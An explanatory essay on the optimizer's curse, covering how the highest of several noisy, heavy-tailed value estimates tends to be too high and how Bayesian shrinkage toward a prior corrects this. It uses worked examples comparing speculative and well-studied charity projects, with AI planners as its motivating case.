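# Choosing among plans when their estimated values are heavy-tailed and noisy

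## Ranking plans by uncertain estimates of their value

Governments, charities and companies often choose among projects by estimating how much good each would do per dollar and funding those with the highest estimates. Some estimates are much rougher than others, so a project can rank highly because it is very good or because someone overestimated it. If the top few projects look tens or hundreds of times better than the rest, the choice depends almost entirely on how far to trust those few estimates. Statisticians, decision analysts and charity evaluators have worked on this problem, and it now also arises for AI systems that draw up plans and score them.

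An AI planner might have many candidate projects, a single estimate of each one's value, and enough money for only one. Researchers already run similar systems. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the registered plans of economics studies and had them predict the results. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts across 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, against 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely figures spread around their average. The model's mean error was 0.098, nearly twice its median, so a minority of forecasts missed by much more than the rest.

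A planner must also turn an effect into a benefit per dollar, which Vivalt's test leaves out. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that AI models were poor at this. GiveWell is a US nonprofit that directs donations to the programs it estimates do the most good per dollar. When it asked AI models to criticize its research, they often estimated how much an objection would lower a program's cost-effectiveness, but GiveWell found no solid basis for those estimates. The models were older than the best in Vivalt's test and may have struggled with GiveWell's many-sheet spreadsheets.

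### True value, estimate and error

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In GiveWell's *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics*, a raffle offers a $10,000 car and sells 500 tickets at $10 each. A ticket has a 1 in 500 chance of winning, so its expected value is $10,000/500 = $20, twice its price, although each ticket wins either the car or nothing.

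A plan's *true value* is the benefit per unit of cost that someone who knew all its details would expect it to deliver. The raffle ticket's true value is $2 per dollar, whether or not it wins. The *estimate* is the planner's calculation of the true value before acting, and the *estimation error* is the gap between the two. If the organizers had really sold 5,000 tickets and the buyer had misread the figure, the true value would be $0.20 per dollar, and the buyer's estimate of $2 would be ten times too high. Rankings go wrong because of estimation errors like this one, not because of bad luck such as losing the raffle.

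A plan can have a high true value and still probably fail. GiveWell thinks that deworming children most likely does little or nothing for their later incomes. But the pills are cheap and there is a small chance of a large effect, so the expected value is often high enough to meet GiveWell's threshold for funding. One disappointing result would not show that the estimate was wrong.

### Unbiased estimates and selection

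A method of estimation is *unbiased* if its errors average out to zero over many projects with the same true value. One can take an unbiased estimate at face value for a project picked at random, but not for a project picked because its estimate was high.

When a planner picks the project with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if every project's estimate is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose two projects each have a true value of 5, and each estimate is independently 3 or 7 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 7 three times out of four, and 3 only when both come out low. It therefore averages 6, though the chosen project is worth 5.

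The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in an over-optimistic forecast of the payoff, not in bad decisions (*The optimizer's curse*, 2026). This is true of the two projects above, where picking the higher figure does no harm, but not when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the planner knows that one project is worth exactly 5, while the other is worth 4 and is equally likely to be estimated at 1 or 7. The planner will pick the worse project half the time. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) describes the same hazard: a funder that simply backed the programs with the largest published effects would systematically favor those with the weakest evidence.

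To correct for this, the planner also needs to know what projects of this kind are usually worth. Statisticians call the distribution of true values among such projects the *prior*. Combining the prior with the estimate using Bayes's rule gives the *posterior* distribution, whose mean is the *adjusted value*.

How much a planner should discount a high estimate depends on how rare high-value projects are. Of 1,000 projects, let 10 have a true value of 100 and the other 990 a true value of 1. The planner correctly estimates all 10 good projects at 100, but mistakenly gives the same estimate to 30 of the ordinary ones. Someone who funds one of these 40 projects at random can expect a value of (10 × 100 + 30 × 1)/40, or about 26. This is the adjusted value, and the *discount*, the raw estimate divided by the adjusted value, is a little under 4. If there were 100 good projects and the same 30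 mistakes, the discount would be only about 1.3.

### Normal, log-normal and power-law quantities

How rare extreme values are depends on the shape of the prior, and three shapes are common. Adult heights roughly follow a *normal* distribution, the bell curve, in which values cluster around an average. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. City sizes vary far more. New York had about 150,000 times the population of the smallest American town in the record book.

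A *log-normal* quantity is one whose logarithm is normally distributed, so its spread is measured by a factor to multiply or divide by rather than an amount to add or subtract. If the base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, that factor is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and roughly two thirds of values lie between the median divided by 3.2 and the median times 3.2.

In a *power law*, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the *tail index*. With a tail index of 1.5, every tenfold rise in x divides that chance by about 32. Newman reports the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one, so his 2.30 for US cities corresponds to a tail index of 1.30. If the tail index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the sample average never converges, however much data one collects. Newman's figure for the deadliness of wars corresponds to a tail index of 0.8.

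The table gives the chance that a single draw exceeds various values. All three distributions have a median of 1.

| Value exceeded | Normal, SD 0.5 | Log-normal, log10 SD 0.5 | Power law, tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^72 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 63 |
| 100 | effectively never | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | effectively never | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 63,000 |

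The log-normal and the power law barely differ at a value of 10, but they differ by a factor of 16 at 100 and about 16,000 at 1,000. How believable an estimate of 1,000 is therefore depends on which distribution applies, and a planner who has seen only ordinary projects will find it hard to tell. Newman makes the related point that, in data generally, a log-normal with a large spread looks like a power law over several powers of ten.

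Both count as *heavy-tailed*. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart reserve the term for distributions whose tails are heavier than any exponential, meaning that for every rate μ > 0, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) has no upper limit as x grows. The log-normal meets this definition, unlike the normal, because its tail shrinks roughly like e^(−(ln x)²/(2σ²)), where σ is the standard deviation of ln X, and (ln x)² eventually grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x.

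### Why multiplied inputs give a roughly log-normal estimate

One reason to expect cost-effectiveness estimates to be log-normal is that they are calculated by multiplying and dividing. Most of GiveWell's models essentially multiply the burden of a problem (such as the number of people who die of malaria) by the share of that burden an intervention removes, then divide by the intervention's cost to get the benefit per dollar.

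Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends toward a normal distribution, almost regardless of their individual distributions. If the logarithm of the estimate is close to normal, the estimate is close to log-normal. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010), on nuclear physics, and *Quantifying Errors in Chemical Kinetics* (2026) use the same argument.

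When independent inputs are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add. Errors in separate inputs therefore partly offset one another, but ordinary uncertainty about each input can still make the product very uncertain. If four inputs are each uncertain by a typical factor of 1.33, which is a log10 standard deviation of 0.125, the log10 standard deviation of the product is √4 × 0.125 = 0.25, a factor of 1.8. If each is uncertain by a factor of 2.4, it is √4 × 0.375 = 0.75, a factor of 5.6.

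The log-normal model is only an approximation. Real models may have only a handful of inputs, and the normal approximation is worst in the tails, where outlying estimates sit. Errors in the inputs can also be correlated, for instance when an optimistic analyst chooses all of them. If the four inputs uncertain by a factor of 2.4 always erred in the same direction and to the same degree, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 32 rather than 5.6. A project that may have no effect, as deworming may have none on incomes, also cannot have a strictly log-normal range of possible effects, because zero has no logarithm.

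### Units for comparing unlike benefits

*Cost-effectiveness* is benefit per unit of cost. Health economists usually report the inverse, the extra cost of each extra unit of health, according to *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to tune the simulations behind such figures. Lower numbers are better on that scale, so ranking is easier if the ratio is inverted to make higher numbers better.

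A common unit of health is the *disability-adjusted life-year*, or DALY. The World Health Organization's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. The measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the healthy years they lose while living with a disability. A death 60 years early counts as 60 DALYs, and ten years with an impairment that removes 40% of full health counts as four. Planners can use DALYs to compare drowning or measles, which mostly kill, with cataracts, which blind people without killing them (examples from Our World in Data's *Burden of disease*).

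DALYs leave out income, so GiveWell uses a broader unit. One unit is the good done by doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. In GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, averting a death is worth about 100 units on average, and averting one year lived with disability is worth 2.3. Preventing severe motor impairment (a weight of about 0.4) in 100 people for 30 years would be worth 0.4 × 100 × 30 × 2.3 = 2,760 units, compared with 10,000 for saving 100 lives. These weights are moral judgments, so someone with other values would get a different ranking from the same facts.

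GiveWell then divides a program's units per dollar by those of a benchmark. For years it called the result a multiple of "cash", meaning cash transfers to poor households. Much of the evidence on cost-effectiveness estimates is in these multiples. GiveWell (2026) puts the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, so doubling one person's consumption for a year costs about $330. A program at 10 times the benchmark delivers about 0.03 units per dollar, so if its only benefit were averting deaths, it would avert one for roughly $3,300. As of May 2026, GiveWell funds programs that are at least 6 times the benchmark.

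The label "cash" has since become misleading. New research led GiveWell to value the cash program behind the old benchmark at three to four times its earlier estimate. In November 2025, GiveWell redefined the benchmark without reference to that program. It kept the unit about the same size, so older and newer multiples remain comparable. GiveWell warns readers not to take any of these estimates literally.

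### A speculative 100 against a well-studied 10

In a numerical example, the planner scores projects as multiples of a benchmark. The true values of the projects it considers are log-normal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units, as in the middle column of the table, and the planner uses this distribution as its prior. The typical project is about as good as the benchmark, one in 44 is at least ten times as good, and one in 32,000 is at least a hundred times as good.

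The planner's errors multiply the true value and are log-normal too. For well-studied projects their log10 standard deviation is 0.25, so about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. For speculative projects it is 0.75, so the same share fall within a factor of 5.6. These sizes are invented but plausible. GiveWell put a bed-net campaign in Uganda at 18 times the benchmark, and its researchers' middle 50% range was 7 to 27 times. If that range came from a log-normal, the log10 standard deviation would be about 0.43, though the range reflects the researchers' uncertainty after they had made skeptical adjustments.

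Speculative and well-studied estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, and their logarithms are unbiased. The raw estimates are too high on average, because an overestimate by a factor of 5.6 adds more than an underestimate by the same factor subtracts. Speculative estimates average 4.4 times the true value, and well-studied ones 1.2 times.

The top two projects on a planner's list are a well-studied one with an estimated value of 10 and a speculative one with an estimated value of 100. If the speculative project's estimate were too high by the typical factor of 5.6, the project would still be worth 18. However, about one speculative project in 75 receives an estimate of 100 or more, while only one in 32,000 is truly worth that much, so more than 99% of the projects with such estimates are worth less than 100. Overestimation is a much smaller concern for the well-studied project,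 since one such project in 27 gets an estimate of at least 10 and one in 44 is truly worth that much. Both estimates should therefore be reduced, the 100 by a larger factor than the 10. The planner has to work out whether that factor is more than ten times as large, which would make the well-studied project the better choice.

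## Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Others had noticed the effect earlier. Thaler (1988) credits Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, with first discussing the related *winner's curse* in 1971. When companies bid for the same oil lease, the winner tends to have overestimated the lease's value. Brown (1974) wrote about a similar bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, and Harrison and March (1984) wrote about the surprises that follow decisions.

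### The proof

In Smith and Winkler's set-up, a decision maker has several options and an unbiased estimate of each one's true value. The estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while working out the true values might cost millions. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimate. The *expected disappointment* is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value.

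Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this average cannot be negative. Let V be the chosen option's estimate and μ its true value. Let V′ and μ′ be the estimate and true value of the option that is really the best, which may or may not be the chosen one. Then

V − μ ≥ V − μ′ ≥ V′ − μ′.

The first inequality holds because no option has a true value above μ′, and the second because no option has an estimate above V. The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so V′ is an unbiased estimate of μ′, and V′ − μ′ averages zero. The disappointment V − μ is never smaller than V′ − μ′, so it averages at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever errors could push another option's estimate above V′. The errors need not be normal, independent or equal in size.

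Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The errors in the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be above or below zero, but the highest of the three is below zero only when all of them are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. Expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if all three options were worth 50 and the standard deviation were 10, the highest estimate would average 58.5.

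### What makes the overestimate larger or smaller

With more options, at least one estimate is more likely to be far too high. The table shows the effect when all the options have the same true value. The second column is for errors that add to the true value. The last two columns are for the planner's projects, where errors multiply the true value, and they show the typical factor (the geometric average) by which the highest estimate exceeds it.

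| Number of options | Additive normal errors, in SDs | Well-studied projects | Speculative projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 times | 14 times |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.2 times | 34 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.2 times | 76 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 times | 270 times |

With additive errors, going from 10 options to 1,000 only about doubles the overestimate. Multiplicative errors produce much larger overestimates. If a planner considered 100 speculative projects that were all exactly as good as the benchmark, the highest estimate would typically be about 76.

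Equal true values are the worst case, because error is less likely to change the winner when one option is clearly better than the rest. To show this, Smith and Winkler gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with an error standard deviation of 1. Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out a simulation mistake that had made their published figures for expected disappointment wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

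| Gap between options (Δ) | Expected disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected overestimate shrinks much more slowly as the options' values move further apart. Even when the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, the highest estimate is too high by more than half a standard deviation.

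When true values differ, expected disappointment grows more than proportionally with the size of the errors. With a gap of 2 and an error standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.21. If the errors double, the gap is only one standard deviation wide, and the expected disappointment becomes 2 × 0.54 = 1.08, about five times as large.

So far the errors have been independent, but estimates often share inputs. Smith and Winkler's example is a company comparing ways to develop an oil field, where every estimate may rely on the same figure for the oil in the ground. Shared errors reduce the overestimate. In the earlier example, two projects were each worth 5 and each estimated at 3 or 7, and with independent errors the higher estimate averaged 6. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are 3 or both are 7, so the higher one averages 5 and the overestimate disappears.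 If the errors always go in opposite directions, one estimate is always 7 and the overestimate doubles to 2.

With normal errors and equal true values, only the part of the error that differs between options makes the highest estimate too high on average. If a shared mistake accounts for three quarters of the variance of each error, the remaining part has half the standard deviation of the whole error, and the average overestimate is half what it would be if the errors were independent. The shared mistake still affects every estimate, so a company that overestimated the oil in a field might choose the best way to develop it and then find that it should have drilled somewhere else.

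Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved upper limits on the average overestimate that hold even if the errors are not normal. The limits depend only on the number of options, the total variance of the errors and how the errors are related. For ten options whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1, independent normal errors give an average overestimate of 1.54. The limit is 2.12 for independent errors of any distribution and 3 for errors related in any way.

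Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the overestimate when choosing among eight settings of one AI language model by their scores on the MMLU-Pro test. When each setting answered its own 8 randomly drawn questions, the winning score averaged 18.9 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best setting. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. Some of the improvement came from giving each setting eight times as many questions. The rest is harder to attribute, but sharing questions helps because an unusually easy set raises every score together.

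### When the ranking itself goes wrong

A planner can choose well even when the winning estimate is too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal separated overestimation from bad choices by simulating a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programs. The programs' true values, in lives saved per million dollars, came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50.

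Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25%. The evaluator still picked the truly best program slightly more than half the time, and most of its other picks were in the true top three. When all the estimates are equally noisy and every program has the same prior, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, so choosing the top one is still the best policy.

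titotal then made 15 of the 30 programs speculative by raising their error standard deviation to 200. Their true values came from the same distribution as before, so they were no better or worse on average than the 15 "grounded" programs. The evaluator now chose a speculative program 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative programs entirely and funding the best-looking grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives.

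One can check this result by calculation. The highest of 15 grounded estimates averages about 194 lives, and the program behind it saves about 155. The highest of 15 speculative estimates averages about 388 lives, twice as many, but the program behind it saves only about 78, half as many as the grounded program. When titotal adjusted each estimate for its reliability before ranking, the evaluator chose a grounded program 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two types 75% of the time.

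The planner's log-normal projects show the same reversal. Among 100 well-studied projects, the highest estimate is typically about 25 times the benchmark, and that project is actually worth about 13 times the benchmark. Among 100 speculative projects, the highest estimate is typically about 180 times the benchmark, but that project is worth only about 5 times the benchmark. A planner who ranked all 200 together would usually fund the speculative project and get less than half the value of the top well-studied one.

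Both calculations assume that speculative projects have the same range of true values as other projects. titotal points out that if one class of projects has errors twice as large and true values twice as spread out, its estimates should be reduced by the same proportion as the others. Speculative projects should therefore be discounted more heavily only if their errors are larger relative to the spread of their true values.

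### When nobody knows which estimates are unreliable

titotal's evaluator could at least tell the speculative programs from the grounded ones. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*, studied a harder case, in which observers judge people or firms by results that depend on both skill and luck. In one of their models early success breeds further success, as when a popular song gets more airplay. The strength of this effect varies from one setting to another, and the observers do not know how strong it is.

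Denrell and Liu's later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, explains that an extreme result is evidence that luck had a strong influence, so it is a poor guide to quality. The top performer can therefore have lower expected quality than someone who did very well but not best.

A planner can face the same problem. Suppose 90% of its projects are well-studied and 10% are speculative, but nobody has recorded which are which. Bayes's rule gives the chance that a project is speculative, given its estimate, and the project's adjusted value:

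| Estimate | Chance that the project is speculative | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 12.6 |
| 75 | 69% | 15.4 |
| 300 | 97% | 12.5 |

The planner should prefer the project estimated at 75 to the one estimated at 300. An estimate of 300 is so rare among well-studied projects that it almost certainly came from a speculative one, which makes it much weaker evidence of the project's value. This reversal depends on the share of projects that are speculative. If half were, a higher estimate would still mean a higher adjusted value, but raising the estimate from 10 to 100 would raise the adjusted value only from 4.7 to 7.7.

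Some evidence for this pattern comes from outside models. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next result.

A Swedish study found more of a plateau than a reversal. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the earnings of 59,000 men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. According to *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a post on the blog Oikofuge, average scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. Test scores measure only part of what makes someone good at a job, so this is a loose test of the theory.

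Stricter selection can lead to worse choices. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, on average half of them skilled, whose performance was skill plus luck. In each period they replaced the worst-performing 10% with new firms. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed. When luck had a power-law tail, the share rose at first and then fell back toward one half, because after many rounds the survivors were mostly firms with enormous luck.

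In that simulation, each firm's luck stayed the same in every period. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck each period, the share of skilled firms rose throughout, even with the heavy-tailed distribution. So a planner who re-runs a flawed model will not expose a lucky error, but a new estimate with independent errors might.

### Whether the overestimate matters if only the order counts

A planner with a single grant to give needs only to find the best project, so one might think an inflated figure for the winner does no harm. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, help to show when this is right. They study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. They define *regret* as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one, which gives the identity

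(winning estimate − chosen option's true value) − (winning estimate − best option's true value) = regret.

The first bracket is the disappointment as Smith and Winkler define it. The figures they had to withdraw closely match the second bracket, which leaves out the cost of choosing the wrong option. With a gap of 1 between options, the disappointment is 0.54 and the second bracket is 0.22, so the regret is 0.32.

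Regret depends only on which option the planner chooses, so a correction that lowers every estimate but keeps them in the same order cannot reduce it. Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest uncorrected estimate limited regret best in their simulations, whose basic model gives every option equally variable outcomes. The objection is therefore sound when the planner must choose one of several equally reliable estimates, but it fails for titotal's mixture of programs and for the planner's, where correcting the estimates changes their order.

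Even when the estimates are equally reliable, the size of the highest one often matters. A funder may have a minimum standard, such as GiveWell's 6 times the benchmark. If three programs are each truly worth 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate averages 6.7. The funder would often approve a program that falls short instead of keeping the money for something better. A company deciding whether to replace an existing product has the same problem, because the improvement must cover the cost of switching. Berman and colleagues warn that removing the bias can make the estimate more variable, which makes it harder to tell whether the new version is better at all.

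Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* describes work he published with Rogard and Lu in 2007 on plans that involve later decisions. A planner will overestimate such a plan if it assumes that it will take the better-looking option at each later decision and uses that option's estimated payoff without adjusting it. A plan that leaves many choices open can then look better than an equally good fixed plan, even if the planner would make each later choice correctly given its information.

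## How far to shrink an estimate of known reliability

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to combine each estimate with a prior before ranking the options. In an example from GiveWell, men's heights have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3 inches, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches. If one man's reading is 99 inches (8 feet 3 inches), the high reading is almost certainly due to measurement error, and the best guess of his height is about 69.3 inches.

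### A weighted average of the prior and the estimate

Suppose true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner sees an estimate V. For each possible true value μ, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability density of μ by the density of the error V − μ that would have produced the estimate. Apart from a constant, the product is

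exp[−(μ − m)²/(2τ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²)].

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal. Its mean lies at the peak, where the slope is zero and (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

adjusted value = wV + (1 − w)m, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the *shrinkage factor*. The variance of the true values is τ², and the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so w is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between projects. In the height example, w is 9/(9 + 900), or about 0.01, so the adjusted height is 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 69 = 69.3 inches.

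In *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, Lindley and Smith (1972) proposed replacing the usual estimates with weighted averages of this kind, and noted that the most extreme values move furthest. With a shrinkage factor of 0.8 and a prior mean of 0, an estimate of 50 falls by 10 and an estimate of 250 falls by 50.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by τ² gives w = 1/(1 + (σ/τ)²), so w depends only on the size of the errors relative to the spread of the true values. A ruler with 30-inch errors is useless for comparing men's heights but good enough for comparing skyscrapers. If σ and τ are equal, w is one half, which is why the LessWrong post *How much do you believe your results?* divides measured performance by 2.

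In titotal's simulated charities, the errors of the grounded programs were half as spread out as the true values, so the shrinkage factor w was 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The errors of the speculative programs were twice as spread out, so w was 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. A speculative program therefore needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. Because the formula squares the ratio of error spread to true-value spread, making already large errors ten times larger divides w by nearly 100.

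### Applying the rule to logarithms

The planner's errors multiply the true value, so they add to its logarithm, and the same rule applies to the logarithms. The planner's prior has a median of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the adjusted logarithm is w × log10 V. The median of the adjusted distribution is therefore V^w.

The mean is higher than the median because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. The gap depends on how much uncertainty remains after the planner has seen the estimate. The remaining variance of the logarithm is (1 − w)τ², and

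adjusted value = V^w × e^(2.65 × (1 − w)τ²),

where 2.65 is (ln 10)²/2 and appears because the spreads are in log10 units. The table works through three projects. The true values have a log10 standard deviation of 0.5, and therefore a variance of 0.25.

| Step | Well-studied, estimate 10 | Speculative, estimate 100 | Well-studied, estimate 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log10 of the estimate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
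| Error variance | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Shrinkage factor | 0.25/0.3125 = 0.80 | 0.25/0.8125 = 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted logarithm | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.60 |
| Median | 6.3 | 4.1 | 40 |
| Remaining variance | 0.050 | 0.173 | 0.050 |
| Mean divided by median | 1.14 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| Adjusted value (mean) | 7.2 | 6.5 | 45 |
| Discount | 1.4 | 15 | 2.2 |

The well-studied project estimated at 10 narrowly beats the speculative one estimated at 100, because the speculative project's discount is 11 times as large while its estimate is only 10 times as large. The speculative project would need an estimate of about 138 to tie. To tie with a well-studied project estimated at 100, it would need an estimate of about 55,000.

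The adjusted values are averages, so the speculative project could still turn out better. If the two errors are independent, the chance of that is about 35%.

A speculative estimate would earn a weight of 0.8 only if the true values of speculative projects had a log10 standard deviation of 1.5. About one speculative project in 11 would then be truly worth 100 or more. A planner who wants to give speculative estimates that much weight because some projects could be extraordinary would have to believe that such projects are this common.

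### Why the planner needs the mean

For speculative projects with an estimate of 100, the mean value of 6.5 is a better guide than the median of 4.1, because a planner who spread money over many such projects would get about 6.5 times the benchmark per dollar. The mean is higher because the half of projects worth more than 4.1 exceed it by more, on average, than the other half fall short. The remaining uncertainty is typically a factor of 2.6 either way, which takes 4.1 down to 1.6 or up to 10.7. These two values average 6.2, close to the exact mean.

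The choice between mean and median can change the ranking. A speculative project estimated at 200 has a median of 5.1 and a mean of 8.1, while the well-studied project estimated at 10 has a median of 6.3 and a mean of 7.2. A planner who ranked by medians would choose the well-studied project and give up about a tenth of the expected benefit. The two rankings disagree for any speculative estimate between about 138 and 398.

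The mean is also the right measure for a planner with a single grant who wants the most expected benefit. A planner who mainly wants to avoid a poor result could reasonably prefer the well-studied project, but that preference is about risk and doesn't affect how the estimate should be corrected.

### Larger estimates get larger discounts

With additive errors and a prior mean of zero, equally reliable estimates all shrink by the same factor. titotal's correction divides every speculative estimate by 5, whether it is 50 lives or 500. With multiplicative errors, the factor grows with the estimate. A speculative project's adjusted value is 3.2 if its estimate is 10, 6.5 if it is 100 and 13 if it is 1,000. Each tenfold rise in the estimate roughly doubles the adjusted value, so the factor grows about fivefold. For well-studied projects, a tenfold rise multiplies the adjusted value by 6.3 and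 the factor by only 1.6.

The adjustment lowers any estimate above the planner's prior mean of 1.94 and raises any estimate below it. For example, it raises the estimate for a speculative project from 1 to 1.6.

A higher estimate always implies a higher true value, on average, than a lower estimate with the same error spread, however large the discount, because V^w rises with V whenever w is above zero. If the errors in the logarithm are normal and their spread is known, this is true for any prior, including a power law. It may not hold if the error spread is unknown, as in the earlier mixture of unlabelled projects, or if the errors grow with the claim, as Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell assumed when he applied the normal formula to charities.

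### Why selection needs no further correction

If the prior and the error spread are right, the project with the highest adjusted value will not, on average, have been adjusted too little. An unbiased estimate is correct on average among projects with the same *true value*, but the planner knows only the estimate. The adjusted value is correct on average among projects with the same *estimate*. Smith and Winkler call conditioning on the estimate "proper conditioning" in a passage quoted under the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

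*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that choosing the project with the highest adjusted value leads to zero expected disappointment. A project's adjusted value is, by definition, its expected true value given the estimates. The chosen project's expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so also on average.

The post adds a second result, which Smith and Winkler did not state explicitly. Ranking by adjusted value never does worse on average than ranking by raw estimate, and it does better if the two methods sometimes pick projects with different adjusted values. To see why, let j be the project with the highest raw estimate. Given the estimates, the expected true values of k and j are their adjusted values, and k's adjusted value is at least as high as j's because the planner chose the project with the highest adjusted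 value.

In titotal's simulations, the adjusted value for the top grounded program was as likely to be too low as too high. When both kinds of program were available, choosing by adjusted value saved more lives on average than always choosing the best-looking grounded program.

A planner can use the same formula for 1,000 projects as for 10. The top estimate among 1,000 will usually be higher, and the formula already shrinks higher estimates more.

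*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) examines when this reasoning holds for experiments at Meta. The ordinary posterior needs no correction for selection if Meta tests many different product changes and launches those with good results, but it does need correcting if Meta tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests.

The planner would face the second situation if an analyst built ten independent speculative models of one project and reported only the highest figure. That figure would typically be 14 times the true value, but the formula assumes that errors are centered on zero. If the analyst reported all ten figures, the planner could average their logarithms, which would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 0.75 to 0.75/√10, or about 0.24, and the formula would work again.

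By contrast, a planner who treats shared errors as independent will correct too much, as titotal warns, because shared errors inflate the winning estimate less than independent ones do. If a shared mistake accounted for three quarters of the grounded programs' error variance, the winner would on average be worth 94% of its estimate, not the 80% the formula gives. To correct by the right amount, the planner has to adjust all the estimates together, because their overall level is evidence about the shared mistake.

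### When the prior or the error spread is wrong

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes an initial puzzle about the proof. A very wide prior gives a shrinkage factor close to 1, which leaves the raw estimates almost unchanged, yet the proof implies no disappointment. This conclusion holds only if the true values are as widely spread as the prior assumes, in which case the best project usually stands far above the rest and errors rarely change the winner.

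A planner who picks a wide prior out of ignorance will shrink too little. If titotal's evaluator thought the true values were twice as spread out as they are, it would use a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.2 for speculative programs. It would then expect the best-looking one to save 194 lives on average instead of 78, about two and a half times the correct figure. Assuming the errors were half as large as they are would have the same effect, because the factor depends only on the ratio between the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors.

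The next table shows how different assumptions affect the planner's two leading projects. Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Well-studied, estimate 10 | Speculative, estimate 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Log10 SD of true values 0.4, not 0.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Log10 SD of true values 0.75 | 9.2 | 21 |
| Median true value 2, not 1 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
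| Log10 SD of speculative errors 0.5, not 0.75 | 7.2 | 14 |
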